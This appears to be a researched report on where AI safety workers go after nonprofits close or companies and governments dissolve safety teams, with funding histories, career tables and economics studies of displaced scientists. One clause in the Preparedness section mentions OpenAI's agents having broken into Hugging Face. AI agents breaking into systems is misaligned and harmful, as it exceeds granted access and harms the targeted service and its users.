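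An organization that wants to protect its staff is better off with several funders than with one. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But the number of funders matters less than how much each one gives and whether they might all stop at once. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna have moved their stake into a nonprofit, so some of the older money may depend on the same shares as the new. Those shares fell from about $95 to $87.64 within days of the sale. The fall cut the estimated value of the company's and its employees' charitable commitments by $12 billion. If a hundred Anthropic employees each give a small institute $10,000 a year, the institute has a hundred donors, but a crash in Anthropic's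 share price could make most of them stop in the same year.

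## What became of small groups that closed for lack of grants?

AI Safety Support, Arkose and the Center for AI Policy all closed between 2023 and 2025, when their grants ran out. Only one person who lost a job in these closures is known to have held a later post in AI safety. AI Safety Support and Arkose helped people get into the field, and the Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress. None of the three organizations did technical research, so their staff had different prospects from those of an Oxford philosopher or a MIRI mathematician.

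### AI Safety Support and the decision that never came

AI Safety Support started in May 2020 as a website and became an incorporated association in Australia that October. It served people early in their careers or moving into the field from other work. It ran online discussion days, a mentorship scheme and a Slack workspace for alignment researchers, and offered a newsletter, free health coaching and fiscal sponsorship. One supporter thought it mattered most to newcomers who had no friends in the field's inner circles.

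AI Safety Support had received $425,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* page. Nearly half of it came from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed that November. The same page dates the group's shutdown to July 2023. Work may have stopped earlier, because JJ, who ran the group, announced the pause some time after it began.

The group ran out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on an application. A few days after announcing the pause, JJ learned that the fund had put off its decision because it was also short of money. JJ concluded that the application must have met the fund's usual standard, since the fund would otherwise have rejected it already.

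A few weeks before that, JJ had talked to someone who could have paid for the whole group for a year. This donor held back because the fund still hadn't decided. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money and must therefore have concerns about the group. If JJ is right, both assumptions were wrong, and a short email from the fund to its applicants might have saved AI Safety Support. (The donor might also have found another reason to say no.)

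By then JJ was burned out and no longer wanted the money. Even with full funding, JJ didn't want to be in charge the next time the group needed a grant. One commenter blamed the closure entirely on lack of funds, arguing that people who don't get paid tend to quit. Burnout and lack of funds are hard to separate as causes, since months of waiting for a grant can wear out the applicant.

The group's fiscal sponsorship survived better than its other services. JJ moved on to lead Ashgro, which handles accounting, grants and personnel matters for AI safety projects. These include projects by AFFINE and Sam Eisenstat that continue some of the research MIRI gave up. AI Safety Support's donation page has also moved to Ashgro.

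The Slack workspace kept running, although JJ wanted someone else to take it over. A commenter expected AI Safety Quest, a grassroots group, to take on several of the other duties. It is unclear whether anyone continued the health coaching. Before it closed, AI Safety Support had also talked about finding a way to sponsor work visas in Britain, and one reader's decision to move there partly depended on this.

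JJ belongs under "other AI safety work". The number of other staff is not on record, and neither is what they did next.

### Arkose's 311 calls

Arkose started with three people: its founder Vael Gates, and Zach Thomas and Audra Zook, who ran operations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it. Arkose mainly called experienced machine learning researchers and engineers to explain the risks of advanced AI and suggest how they could work on those risks.

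Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 of these professionals. It found 179 of them by emailing people who had published at one of three leading machine learning conferences. It contacted 200 to 500 people a week, and 2.3 percent responded. Calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96 percent of participants had only one. Afterwards, 114 people set themselves goals that Arkose would check on.

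Arkose reported that 78 percent of participants said their first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. But only 52 percent of the 311 participants had given feedback, so the figure represents about 126 people. The true share could be anywhere from 41 percent, if the call helped none of those who didn't answer, to 89 percent, if it helped them all. It is probably well below 89 percent, because people who found a call useless had little reason to fill in a form about it.

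The form also went out right after the call, when people could only predict what they would do. Arkose gave more detail on an earlier batch of 86 answers, in which about 62 percent of people expected the call to speed them up by up to three months, 14 percent expected between three months and a year, and three people reported a significant change of direction. Arkose considered speeding up a professor by one to three months a great outcome. A funder who mainly wanted people who would never otherwise have entered the field might have counted only the three who changed direction.

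Arkose sent another survey six months after each call and says people had taken a variety of concrete steps by then. It didn't publish individual cases, to protect people's privacy, so outsiders had little evidence besides the first form.

Shortly before it closed, Arkose publicly asked for $200,000. Together with its remaining money, this would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 calls, or $250 to $670 of new money per call. Arkose had been making about 200 calls a year, so even 300 would have been a 50% increase.

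Funders gave Arkose little or no feedback, although several said it was close to their bar for funding. Victoria Brook, who had succeeded Gates as director in 2024, could only guess that they worried a clumsy first contact would put senior researchers off AI safety. With little funding left, she closed Arkose rather than redesign it without knowing what funders objected to.

Gates is easy to trace but left before the closure and so wasn't displaced by it. FAR.AI's page *Vael Gates* lists Gates as head of content there. In January 2026 Gates founded Humans in Control, which organizes volunteers to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US presidential election. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, took over on 10 August, and Gates stayed on to help while looking for a more suitable role. Gates has worked at three AI safety organizations in about two years and apparently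 chose each move.

Brook's website still describes her as Arkose's director, so she counts as "unknown", though she had worked on AI risk for about five years and may well have continued. Thomas and Zook also count as "unknown", and they may have left before Arkose closed.

### From easy money to none

The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to require safety audits of the most advanced AI systems. Under its model bill, private auditors would check these systems, and a small government office could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group in June 2023. In less than two years, its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of the bills passed.

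At first the group found donors more easily than employees. Green-Lowe estimated that in 2024 it took him about 80 hours to find and recruit a new employee, and one hour to raise a year's salary for that person. Several donors gave six-figure sums after one half-hour video call. He hired as fast as he could, and the team reached its full size of ten in January 2025.

Funding then fell by more than half. By May the group had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month, nearly all of it on salaries and health insurance. Green-Lowe considered a smaller team but decided it couldn't do the job. Two lobbyists were already covering all 535 members of Congress, and they needed policy experts and organizers to support them. He asked the public for donations and encouraged his staff to look for other work, which some were already doing. The group closed later that year.

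Eight funders and individual donors had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI. Green-Lowe said none of them could give him a specific criticism of the group's work. Some preferred other projects, some had lost faith in politics as a way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the group wasn't worth funding.

### Was it the group or the funders?

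Former staff have offered three explanations: the group's own mistakes, an unreasonably high bar for advocacy and a bias towards research. One former researcher thinks the mistakes mattered a good deal. The group hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders also disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early.

One of them was Thomas Larsen, a co-founder, who left in spring 2024. By Green-Lowe's account, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, thought there was little time left before superintelligence, and preferred research, writing and forecasting to the group's daily work. Green-Lowe came to believe donors read far too much into this departure. They may have, but donors can reasonably worry when a co-founder leaves within a year because he doubts the group can succeed.

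The former researcher had set out to argue that funders were against advocacy in general, but partly changed position after several people who knew the funders said the group's own shortcomings had mattered more. This concession deserves some weight because the researcher had hoped to show the opposite, although the researcher's sources may all have heard the same stories.

There is also good evidence that the group faced a high bar for funding. Its American tax status let it lobby freely, but donations to such nonprofits aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations and matching schemes can't give to them. Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe that its bar for these groups was especially high because money for them was scarce. It praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and found its lobbying record too weak, though it gave no examples of these weaknesses.

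The former researcher guessed that roughly $20 million a year goes to direct advocacy on AI safety. On that guess, the group's $1.6 million budget would have taken about 8 percent of the total. A donor could think well of the group and still prefer to fund a rival with more experienced lobbyists.

The third explanation, bias, relies mainly on staff numbers. Green-Lowe counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and four people with academic backgrounds for every political expert at the major funders. Grantmakers may well feel more comfortable judging a research paper than a meeting with a congressional aide. But their backgrounds presumably didn't change much between 2024, when the group could raise enough for a salary in an hour, and 2025, when it could raise almost nothing. Bias therefore can't easily explain why income suddenly halved, though it might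 explain why some funders never gave.

In the meantime, Larsen had also left, the team had grown to ten, and more groups were competing for the same donors. Open Philanthropy had supported another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed several, including this one. So advocacy was harder to fund than research, but some funders did support it.

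Some commenters suspected that funders with stakes in AI companies avoid anyone who wants to slow those companies down. One of them noted an exception, Jaan Tallinn, who invested early in Anthropic but still funded the Center for AI Policy. Another, who works in government relations, suggested that hostile press coverage had made donors nervous about being linked to lobbying.

### How much do eight refusals prove?

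A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal didn't donate because outsiders can't see whether a lobbying group offends people, proposes unrealistic laws or uses up time that congressional staff would otherwise give to better advocates. The reader argued that professional funders can find this out more easily, and that they had read the same strong case and declined. Green-Lowe agreed that these were good criteria, and said he would probably have accepted a funder's verdict if it had included details about them.

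The reader's argument works well if the funders decided independently. Suppose a group is equally likely to be good or bad, and each funder turns down half of the good groups that apply and 90 percent of the bad ones. One refusal raises the probability that the group is bad from 50 to 64 percent, and eight independent refusals raise it to 99 percent. But if one funder investigates and the other seven copy its answer, the probability stays at 64 percent after all eight refusals.

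Some funders relied at least partly on other people's judgment. One evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the group that he or she was not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. Other donors told Green-Lowe that they had relied on third parties. AI Safety Support's would-be donor went further and treated another funder's silence as a bad sign, although the silence apparently had nothing to do with quality.

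Some of the refusals are also poor evidence about this group's quality. A donor who has given up on politics would turn down an excellent lobbying organization too, and so would a foundation that can't legally pay for lobbying. Without those, the eight refusals probably amount to two or three independent judgments. These are still evidence of real weaknesses, and they fit what the former researcher admitted, but they are much too weak to show that the group was worthless. The former researcher found nobody who thought it had done more harm than good.

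Green-Lowe wanted funders to score applications against written criteria, as he had done for five years with grants for homelessness services. One grantmaker objected that applicants would try to inflate their scores, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that a funder can also score the quality of meetings, and can overrule the total if it looks wrong. The scores would also have helped the people he hired. He says that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have turned the job down or changed the group's work, and some of the ten might never have taken jobs that were about to disappear.

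### Where lobbyists and organizers can go

The Center for AI Policy seems to have had ten people on its team in its last weeks, not counting one who had just resigned and a manager from an outside firm. Their later jobs have not been established, so all ten count as "unknown".

| Organization | People displaced | Other AI safety work | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support | JJ and an unknown number of others | 1 | All the others |
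| Arkose | Up to 3 | 0 | Up to 3 |
| Center for AI Policy | About 10 | 0 | About 10 |

Nobody is known to belong to the remaining three classes. Among the 14 people who can be named, the exit rate is between zero and 93 percent. Green-Lowe published his team's names and careers, so a few hours of searching LinkedIn would probably narrow that range a great deal.

Those careers give some idea of who was most likely to leave. The three people in government relations each had at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill. Between them they had worked on transport, online privacy and emergency calls, and for a drone delivery company. A community organizer, a fundraiser and an economist also came from outside AI safety. All six had skills that many other Washington employers would pay for, and Green-Lowe says they accepted below-market pay to work for him. Only three of the ten clearly had earlier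 experience in AI safety.

Marc Ross, the communications director, resigned in May 2025 to write a book on globalization, so he left the field, at least for a while. He doesn't count as displaced because he resigned, but his employer had only weeks of money left at the time.

Staff who wanted to stay in AI safety advocacy had few places to apply. Later in 2025 the former researcher listed seven other organizations doing this work, five of which were also looking for money. The researcher knew of more than ten fellowships that train people for AI safety research but none that leads directly into advocacy. MIRI's former contractor had moved between jobs through a training course and a mentoring programme, but a junior policy analyst had no equivalent. Most people already working in AI safety advocacy had more than ten years' experience.

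Experienced lobbyists may find it easier than technical researchers to come back to the field. Humans in Control chose Warnow to replace Gates because he had spent years organizing climate campaigns and working on elections, and he had become concerned about advanced AI only later. If other advocacy groups hire in the same way, a lobbyist who spends three years in telecoms after a closure would still have most of the experience they want, whereas a technical researcher would have much more to catch up on after the same time away from a fast-moving subject.

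Job prospects probably vary more among support staff. Thomas and Zook could do operations work almost anywhere, and Ashgro has advertised for operations staff. Brook's experience persuading machine learning professors to think about catastrophic risk is far more specialized, and most of the employers who would value it depend on the same funders that turned Arkose down.

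## Where do people go when a company or a government breaks up a safety team?

When OpenAI breaks up a safety team, it usually moves most of the members to other teams. Several of the leaders have resigned instead, and the best known of them soon joined a rival or started their own companies. The staff of Arkose and the Center for AI Policy, by contrast, all had to look for new employers at once. The US government's AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, but its first leaders have left and its technical staff are hard to trace.

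OpenAI reorganized its safety work four times between May 2024 and July 2026, or five times if the Financial Times is right about the Preparedness team. The company has named hardly any of the people whose jobs disappeared. Most of those who can be traced resigned, so they are a poor guide to what happened to everyone else.

### Superalignment, May 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. They resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

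OpenAI moved the team's remaining members to other research teams, according to IT之家's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article on eight departed safety leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, told Goldman that some of them could work on similar projects in their new teams. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, so those who kept their jobs and did similar work may still have had less freedom than before.

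OpenAI's long-term safety team may have been breaking up before its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned, although their departure is usually given as the reason it ended. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI said at the time that it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research, and that this had begun "weeks ago". OpenAI had an obvious reason to present the change as planned, but Leike's complaints also suggest that the trouble started earlier. He wrote that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get enough computing power. Lawfare, which quotes him, concludes that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. That is a lot to infer from one team's shortage of computing power, though Leike agreed with the conclusion.

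Leike joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research, so he belongs under "same research programme elsewhere". Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $1 billion by September 2024, or $100 million per employee, according to Fortune (2024). All of the company's research is about safe superintelligence, but it wants to build superintelligence as well as make it safe, so he is counted here under "related work", though "other AI safety work" would also be defensible.

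The less well-known researchers are harder to trace. Goldman names seven who had left OpenAI by August 2024: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. They had worked on the safety of future AI systems, though not necessarily all on the Superalignment team, and Goldman doesn't say where they went. Some of them probably followed Leike to Anthropic. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, mentions several former OpenAI staff who had moved there. All seven count as "unknown" for now, but they are published researchers, and an afternoon's search would probably find where most of them went.

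John Schulman, another co-founder, also left that August and went to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that about six months later he moved to a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He was working on alignment at Anthropic in September 2024, but by the following spring he was at a company that develops AI more generally, so he now counts as "related work".

A few people left before the team broke up. Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe quit the governance team, and William Saunders left earlier in 2024. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In August 2024 he and Saunders wrote to a California state senator to dispute OpenAI's objections to an AI safety bill. Saunders was still involved in the subject some months after leaving, but the letter doesn't show what job he had, if any, so he counts as "unknown",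 as does O'Keefe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had also left by May 2024. OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking information (Fortune, 2024), so he does not count as displaced. But he had evidently joined OpenAI's safety researchers after losing his post at FTX's Future Fund.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on its own and the world's readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after six years and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the company would spread the staff among other teams, but OpenAI did not publish a list of who went where. The members who studied AI's economic effects moved as a group to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. For them, little may have changed except their manager, while their colleagues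 had to fit into teams with their own projects.

When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that neither it nor any other leading AI company was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He urged his colleagues to take their own actions and words seriously because these would shape the company's culture, but he did not tell them all to leave. He later moved to other AI safety work, founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

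OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, so it was less clearly a safety team than Superalignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist.

A spokesperson called this a routine reorganization. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, the spokesperson said the rest of the team was six or seven people and could not say exactly where they had gone, but said they were doing similar work. By the company's account, none of them had left the field. Without that account, they would all count as "unknown", because a person can stay at OpenAI and work only on products unrelated to safety.

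Achiam resigned in July 2026, about five months after his team ended. He wrote that he had been considering leaving for a long time and that no single reason or event had prompted it. He also thought it now seemed feasible to pursue the mission outside the leading AI companies, so he may well remain in AI safety. Because his next post is not on record, he counts as "unknown".

The team leader's case is hard to classify. OpenAI displaced him in February when it ended his team, but he kept a job there and chose to leave in July. The result of a survey would depend on its date, since everyone from the team still worked at OpenAI in March but he was gone by August. Nobody seems to have checked on the other six or seven members since the company reassigned them.

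### The merger of safety and research, July 2026

The same week Achiam resigned, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose role expanded from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Chen explained the change in a memo quoted by Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*. He said the company was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, so safety work needed more coordination than ever before.

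Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that week that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over in 2024 from Lilian Weng, who went on to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's start-up. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head. The reports don't mention a new job for Heidecke.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. But Glaese was already head of alignment, so the safety teams' new boss came from their own field. The merger also differs from the three earlier episodes because it changed reporting lines without ending the teams. On that description, it displaced nobody except possibly Heidecke.

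Whether the change displaced Heidecke depends on why he left, and he said nothing publicly at the time. OpenAI says he decided to leave while it was bringing safety closer to the rest of its research. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists his exit among many that summer, including those of the chief revenue officer and the head of ethics. One anonymous source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. If that was true of Heidecke, he would not count as displaced. But the remark wasn't about him in particular, and unnamed colleagues are not always fair to people who have just left.

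Sandhini Agarwal, who had also led safety teams at OpenAI, left in July too. Axios doesn't give her reasons or her next employer.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* (Palazzolo) reports that the company moved the team's founding head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to a different research role in the summer of 2024. Mądry then worked on AI reasoning until he left OpenAI in May 2026, and his work since then is unknown. After his successor on the Preparedness team also stepped down, a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

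The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closed the team in July 2026, a few weeks after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It also reported that senior staff in existing teams took over the team's duties, with one person responsible for biological risks and another for cyberattacks. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which retells the report, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the restructuring would bring safety and security closer to model development.

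OpenAI denies disbanding the team. It says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, adds that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, different senior people handle different risks. The accounts differ on whether those people and their staff still form a team. The answer could depend on things outsiders can't see, such as whether the group has its own budget or whether anyone below Jain is responsible for all of its work. Internal organization charts from June and August would probably settle it.

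The staff apparently kept their jobs, and the change made little practical difference to them at first. Even the head of the team stayed at the company. There is no record of the team's size or of any departures linked to the change. CTech relays reports of frustration and burnout among OpenAI's employees. If some of the Preparedness staff resign, it may take months, as it did with Achiam.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The researchers dispute that reason, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). These counts exclude the dismissals because no team closed.

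### Twenty people who left OpenAI

The table includes the people already named who left, except the head of ethics and those OpenAI dismissed. It also includes Andrea Vallone, who led research on how OpenAI's models should respond to people in sensitive situations, such as a mental health crisis. She left at the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic's alignment team.

| Destination class | Person | Role at OpenAI | Left | Later work |
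|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same research programme elsewhere | Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | May 2024 | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| Other AI safety work | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project |
| Other AI safety work | Miles Brundage | Led AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Founded an institute that promotes audits |
| Other AI safety work | Andrea Vallone | Led research on model policy | Late 2025 | Anthropic's alignment team |
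| Related work | Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment | May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Related work | John Schulman | Co-founder and researcher | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Murati's start-up |
| Related work | Lilian Weng | Led safety systems | November 2024 | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Unknown | Joshua Achiam | Led Mission Alignment | July 2026 | – |
| Unknown | Johannes Heidecke | Led safety systems | Announced July 2026 | – |
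| Unknown | Aleksander Mądry | First head of Preparedness | May 2026 | – |
| Unknown | Sandhini Agarwal | Led safety teams | July 2026 | – |
| Unknown | William Saunders, Cullen O'Keefe | Safety and governance staff | By May 2024 | – |
| Unknown | Kirchner, Burns, Wu, Uesato, Bills, Burda, Markov | Safety researchers | By August 2024 | – |

Destinations are known for seven of the twenty. None of the seven went to unrelated work, so the exit rate is between zero and 65 percent, depending on where the other thirteen went. If general AI development counts as an exit, the range is 15 to 80 percent.

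Of the seven people who can be traced, three went to Anthropic at some point and the other four founded or co-founded an organization. These outcomes are unusual for people leaving a job. Sutskever and Schulman had co-founded OpenAI, and most of the others had run teams there. A researcher in their second job would have had a harder time starting a company, though probably not much trouble getting hired by one.

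The table also provides little evidence about researchers who were displaced in the strict sense. Most of the people in it resigned, and some had led teams that OpenAI kept. The table omits the members of Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment who lost their posts and accepted new ones inside the company, because almost none of their names are public. Their exit rate may be close to zero, at least in the first few months.

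### Why this is unlike a nonprofit's closure

OpenAI could reassign people easily when it broke up its first two teams because its rapid growth had created plenty of vacancies. It grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later. By contrast, MIRI mostly wanted writers and policy staff when it parted with its mathematicians. Coefficient Giving's priorities team is a better comparison for OpenAI's teams than MIRI, since Coefficient Giving also had other work its researchers could do.

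Reassigned researchers also keep their salaries, so an OpenAI researcher who dislikes the new team can look for another job while still being paid, whereas Abram Demski had to apply for grants after his salary stopped. They also have no employment gap to explain. However, the new team may have different priorities, and nobody outside the organization will notice if a researcher gradually stops doing safety work.

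People who leave an AI company also have wealthier backers to turn to. Safe Superintelligence raised its $1 billion within about four months of Sutskever's resignation, while Arkose closed after it failed to raise $200,000. Investors backed Sutskever because they hoped to make a profit, which no investor could have expected from Arkose. Access to investors helps technical researchers far more than people in governance or support roles, whose work rarely leads to anything a company can sell. Brundage and Kokotajlo both founded nonprofits, so they depend on donors, as the small groups that closed did.

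Researchers may also leave an AI company in protest, which is rare when a nonprofit runs out of money. Leike's departure was the clearest case. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* found that safety staff who resigned often cited changes in the company's culture and too little investment in safety.

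Others gave different reasons. Schulman said that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to that research. Weng praised the company's work when she left. These statements deserve some weight, but perhaps less than Leike's, because people who plan to stay in a small industry have good reason to leave politely, and Leike had little to gain from antagonizing his former employer.

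Some resignations in protest belong in any estimate of what reorganizations do to people, even if they look voluntary. If a company denies a team the computing power it needs until its leader resigns, then cites the resignation as its reason for closing the team, the leader has lost much the same thing as someone whose post was abolished. For Superalignment, whether leaving counts as resignation or displacement depends on what OpenAI was doing in the weeks before Leike left, which only the company can show.

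### The US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute tested advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models.

In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, news outlets reported that NIST was about to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees. These employees are usually in their first year or two, and the US government can dismiss them much more easily than long-serving ones. NIST's safety institute was barely a year old and had hired most of its staff recently. Dismissing probationary employees would spare most of an older agency, but it could have removed nearly everyone at the institute, even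 if nobody had singled out AI safety.

The dismissals that followed at NIST seem to have been much smaller. Nobody seems to have published how many were at the safety institute. The 2025 count of the field lists about ten people at the organization that replaced the institute, but without a comparable figure from January 2025, it's unclear how many had left.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was to develop voluntary standards and test AI systems for risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An employee who had tested models for hacking skills could continue that work for the same employer, and would count as "same research programme". An employee who had worked on other kinds of harm might have kept the job but had to change subject, like a reassigned researcher at OpenAI.

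The institute's leaders are easier to trace. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early February 2025, before the reports of mass dismissals. Her departure looks more like the usual turnover after a change of president than displacement. She later joined Anthropic to work on socially beneficial uses of its models, which counts as "related work". Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, who had earlier founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that returned its FTX grant, has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, so he counts under "other AI safety work", although a board seat is seldom a full-time job.

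The center's leadership remained unstable, and the director who resigned in July 2026 had held the post for three months. His next job is unknown. Of these three leaders, one is still in AI safety, one is in related work and one is untraced. The exit rate is between zero and 33 percent, or between 33 and 67 percent if Kelly's move counts as an exit.

The available evidence is not enough to classify where any of the technical staff went. They probably had good prospects, because AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute need people who can test models for dangerous capabilities. But those who left in early 2025 were competing with many other dismissed federal employees, and some may have wanted to stay in Washington, where there are fewer such jobs. A staff list from before February 2025 would be the place to start tracing them.

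## What do studies of displaced scientists in other fields show?

Nobody has compared people who lost jobs in AI safety with similar people who kept theirs. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from a list of where former staff went how many would have moved on anyway. Economists have made such comparisons for biomedical researchers, Soviet scientists and corporate inventors, using tax records, publications and patents that cover thousands of people. These studies are the best available guide to how large the effects of a closure might be, though AI safety differs from all three fields in important ways.

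### Laboratories whose grants came late

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of American biomedical research through renewable multi-year grants. Renewals sometimes arrive late, leaving a gap in the laboratory's funding. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied what happened to laboratory staff when the gap lasted more than 30 days. They concentrated on laboratories with only one R01, the NIH's standard research project grant.

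They linked universities' payment records, which show who worked in each laboratory, to US earnings and tax records. This let them follow people who had left research altogether, whom a search of publications or LinkedIn pages tends to miss.

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Simply comparing the two groups of laboratories after the gap could mislead, because those with late renewals might have had weaker staff to begin with. Comparing the same laboratories before and after could also mislead, because postdocs and students leave all the time. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons, as in this invented example:

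| Share of staff not working in the US | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with a funding gap | 4% | 11% | 7 points |
| Laboratories without a gap | 3% | 7% | 4 points |
| Estimated effect of the gap | | | 3 points |

The laboratories without a gap show how many people would have left anyway, so the method subtracts their change from the change in the other group. This also removes the one-point difference that existed before the gap. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if all the money had come on time. If the laboratories with late renewals were already losing people faster, it would wrongly attribute the extra losses to the gap. Researchers usually check whether the two groups had similar trends in earlier periods.

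Tham and colleagues found that a funding gap raised the probability of not working in the US by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, which implies a rise from about 7.5 to 10.5 percent. About half of the additional people not working in the US seem to have left the country permanently. They were 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year, so most had probably not moved to laboratories abroad.

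Those who still worked in the US earned 20 percent less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Postdocs and graduate students saw larger effects on employment and publishing, and trainees and other non-faculty staff had the largest pay losses. Professors usually keep their posts when a grant ends, but a postdoc's salary often comes directly from the grant.

An earlier study, *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023), found that laboratories affected by a funding gap cut their spending by half over the period from three months before the gap to a year after it. In the worst month the cut exceeded 90 percent. Most of the savings came from spending less on staff pay, and laboratories with other grants coped better.

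### What a late grant has in common with a closure

The NIH eventually renewed these grants. When a nonprofit like Arkose closes, its staff have no late payment to wait for and no laboratory to return to, so the effect on them ought to be larger than 3 points. A late renewal is also weak evidence of the quality of the research. An AI safety group that runs out of money has usually had several grant applications refused, and other funders may hold these refusals against its former staff.

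People with machine learning skills, however, can find well-paid work much more easily than most biologists. Few would stay unemployed for long, and a researcher who left a nonprofit for an AI company would probably earn more. A study of AI safety closures would therefore have to record what people worked on afterward. If it measured only employment and pay, it could find that closures did no harm even if half the people affected had stopped working on safety. Those measures would be less misleading for philosophers, lobbyists and operations staff, whose prospects are probably closer to those of the people in the NIH study.

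The difference between trainees and faculty is probably the finding that applies best to AI safety. Nearly everyone at the Future of Humanity Institute was on a short contract, and many individual grantees in the field have no employer. Even a senior AI safety researcher can be in much the same position as a postdoc who depends on one grant, though with more publications.

An effect as small as the one in the NIH study could exist in AI safety, but the field is so small that a direct test would be almost impossible. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 7.5 to 10.5 percent at the usual level of statistical significance, a study would need about 1,400 people in each group, and the whole field has only about 1,100 full-time equivalents. A difference of 30 percentage points would be much easier to detect.

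A comparison group would also be hard to find. When a large institute closes, its former staff apply for the same few vacancies as everyone else in the field. Some researchers who kept their jobs then fail to get better ones, so the closure affects them too. This is less of a problem in biomedical research, which is so large that one laboratory's late grant hardly changes anyone else's prospects.

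### Five hundred dollars for a Soviet scientist

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 nearly ended public funding for its scientists, and some went months without pay. By 1993, according to Russian government estimates, the number of researchers had fallen by 35 percent in higher education and 31 percent in industrial science, but by only 6.5 percent at the Academy of Sciences, where most basic research took place. Many of the Academy's scientists still had jobs but could hardly live on their salaries.

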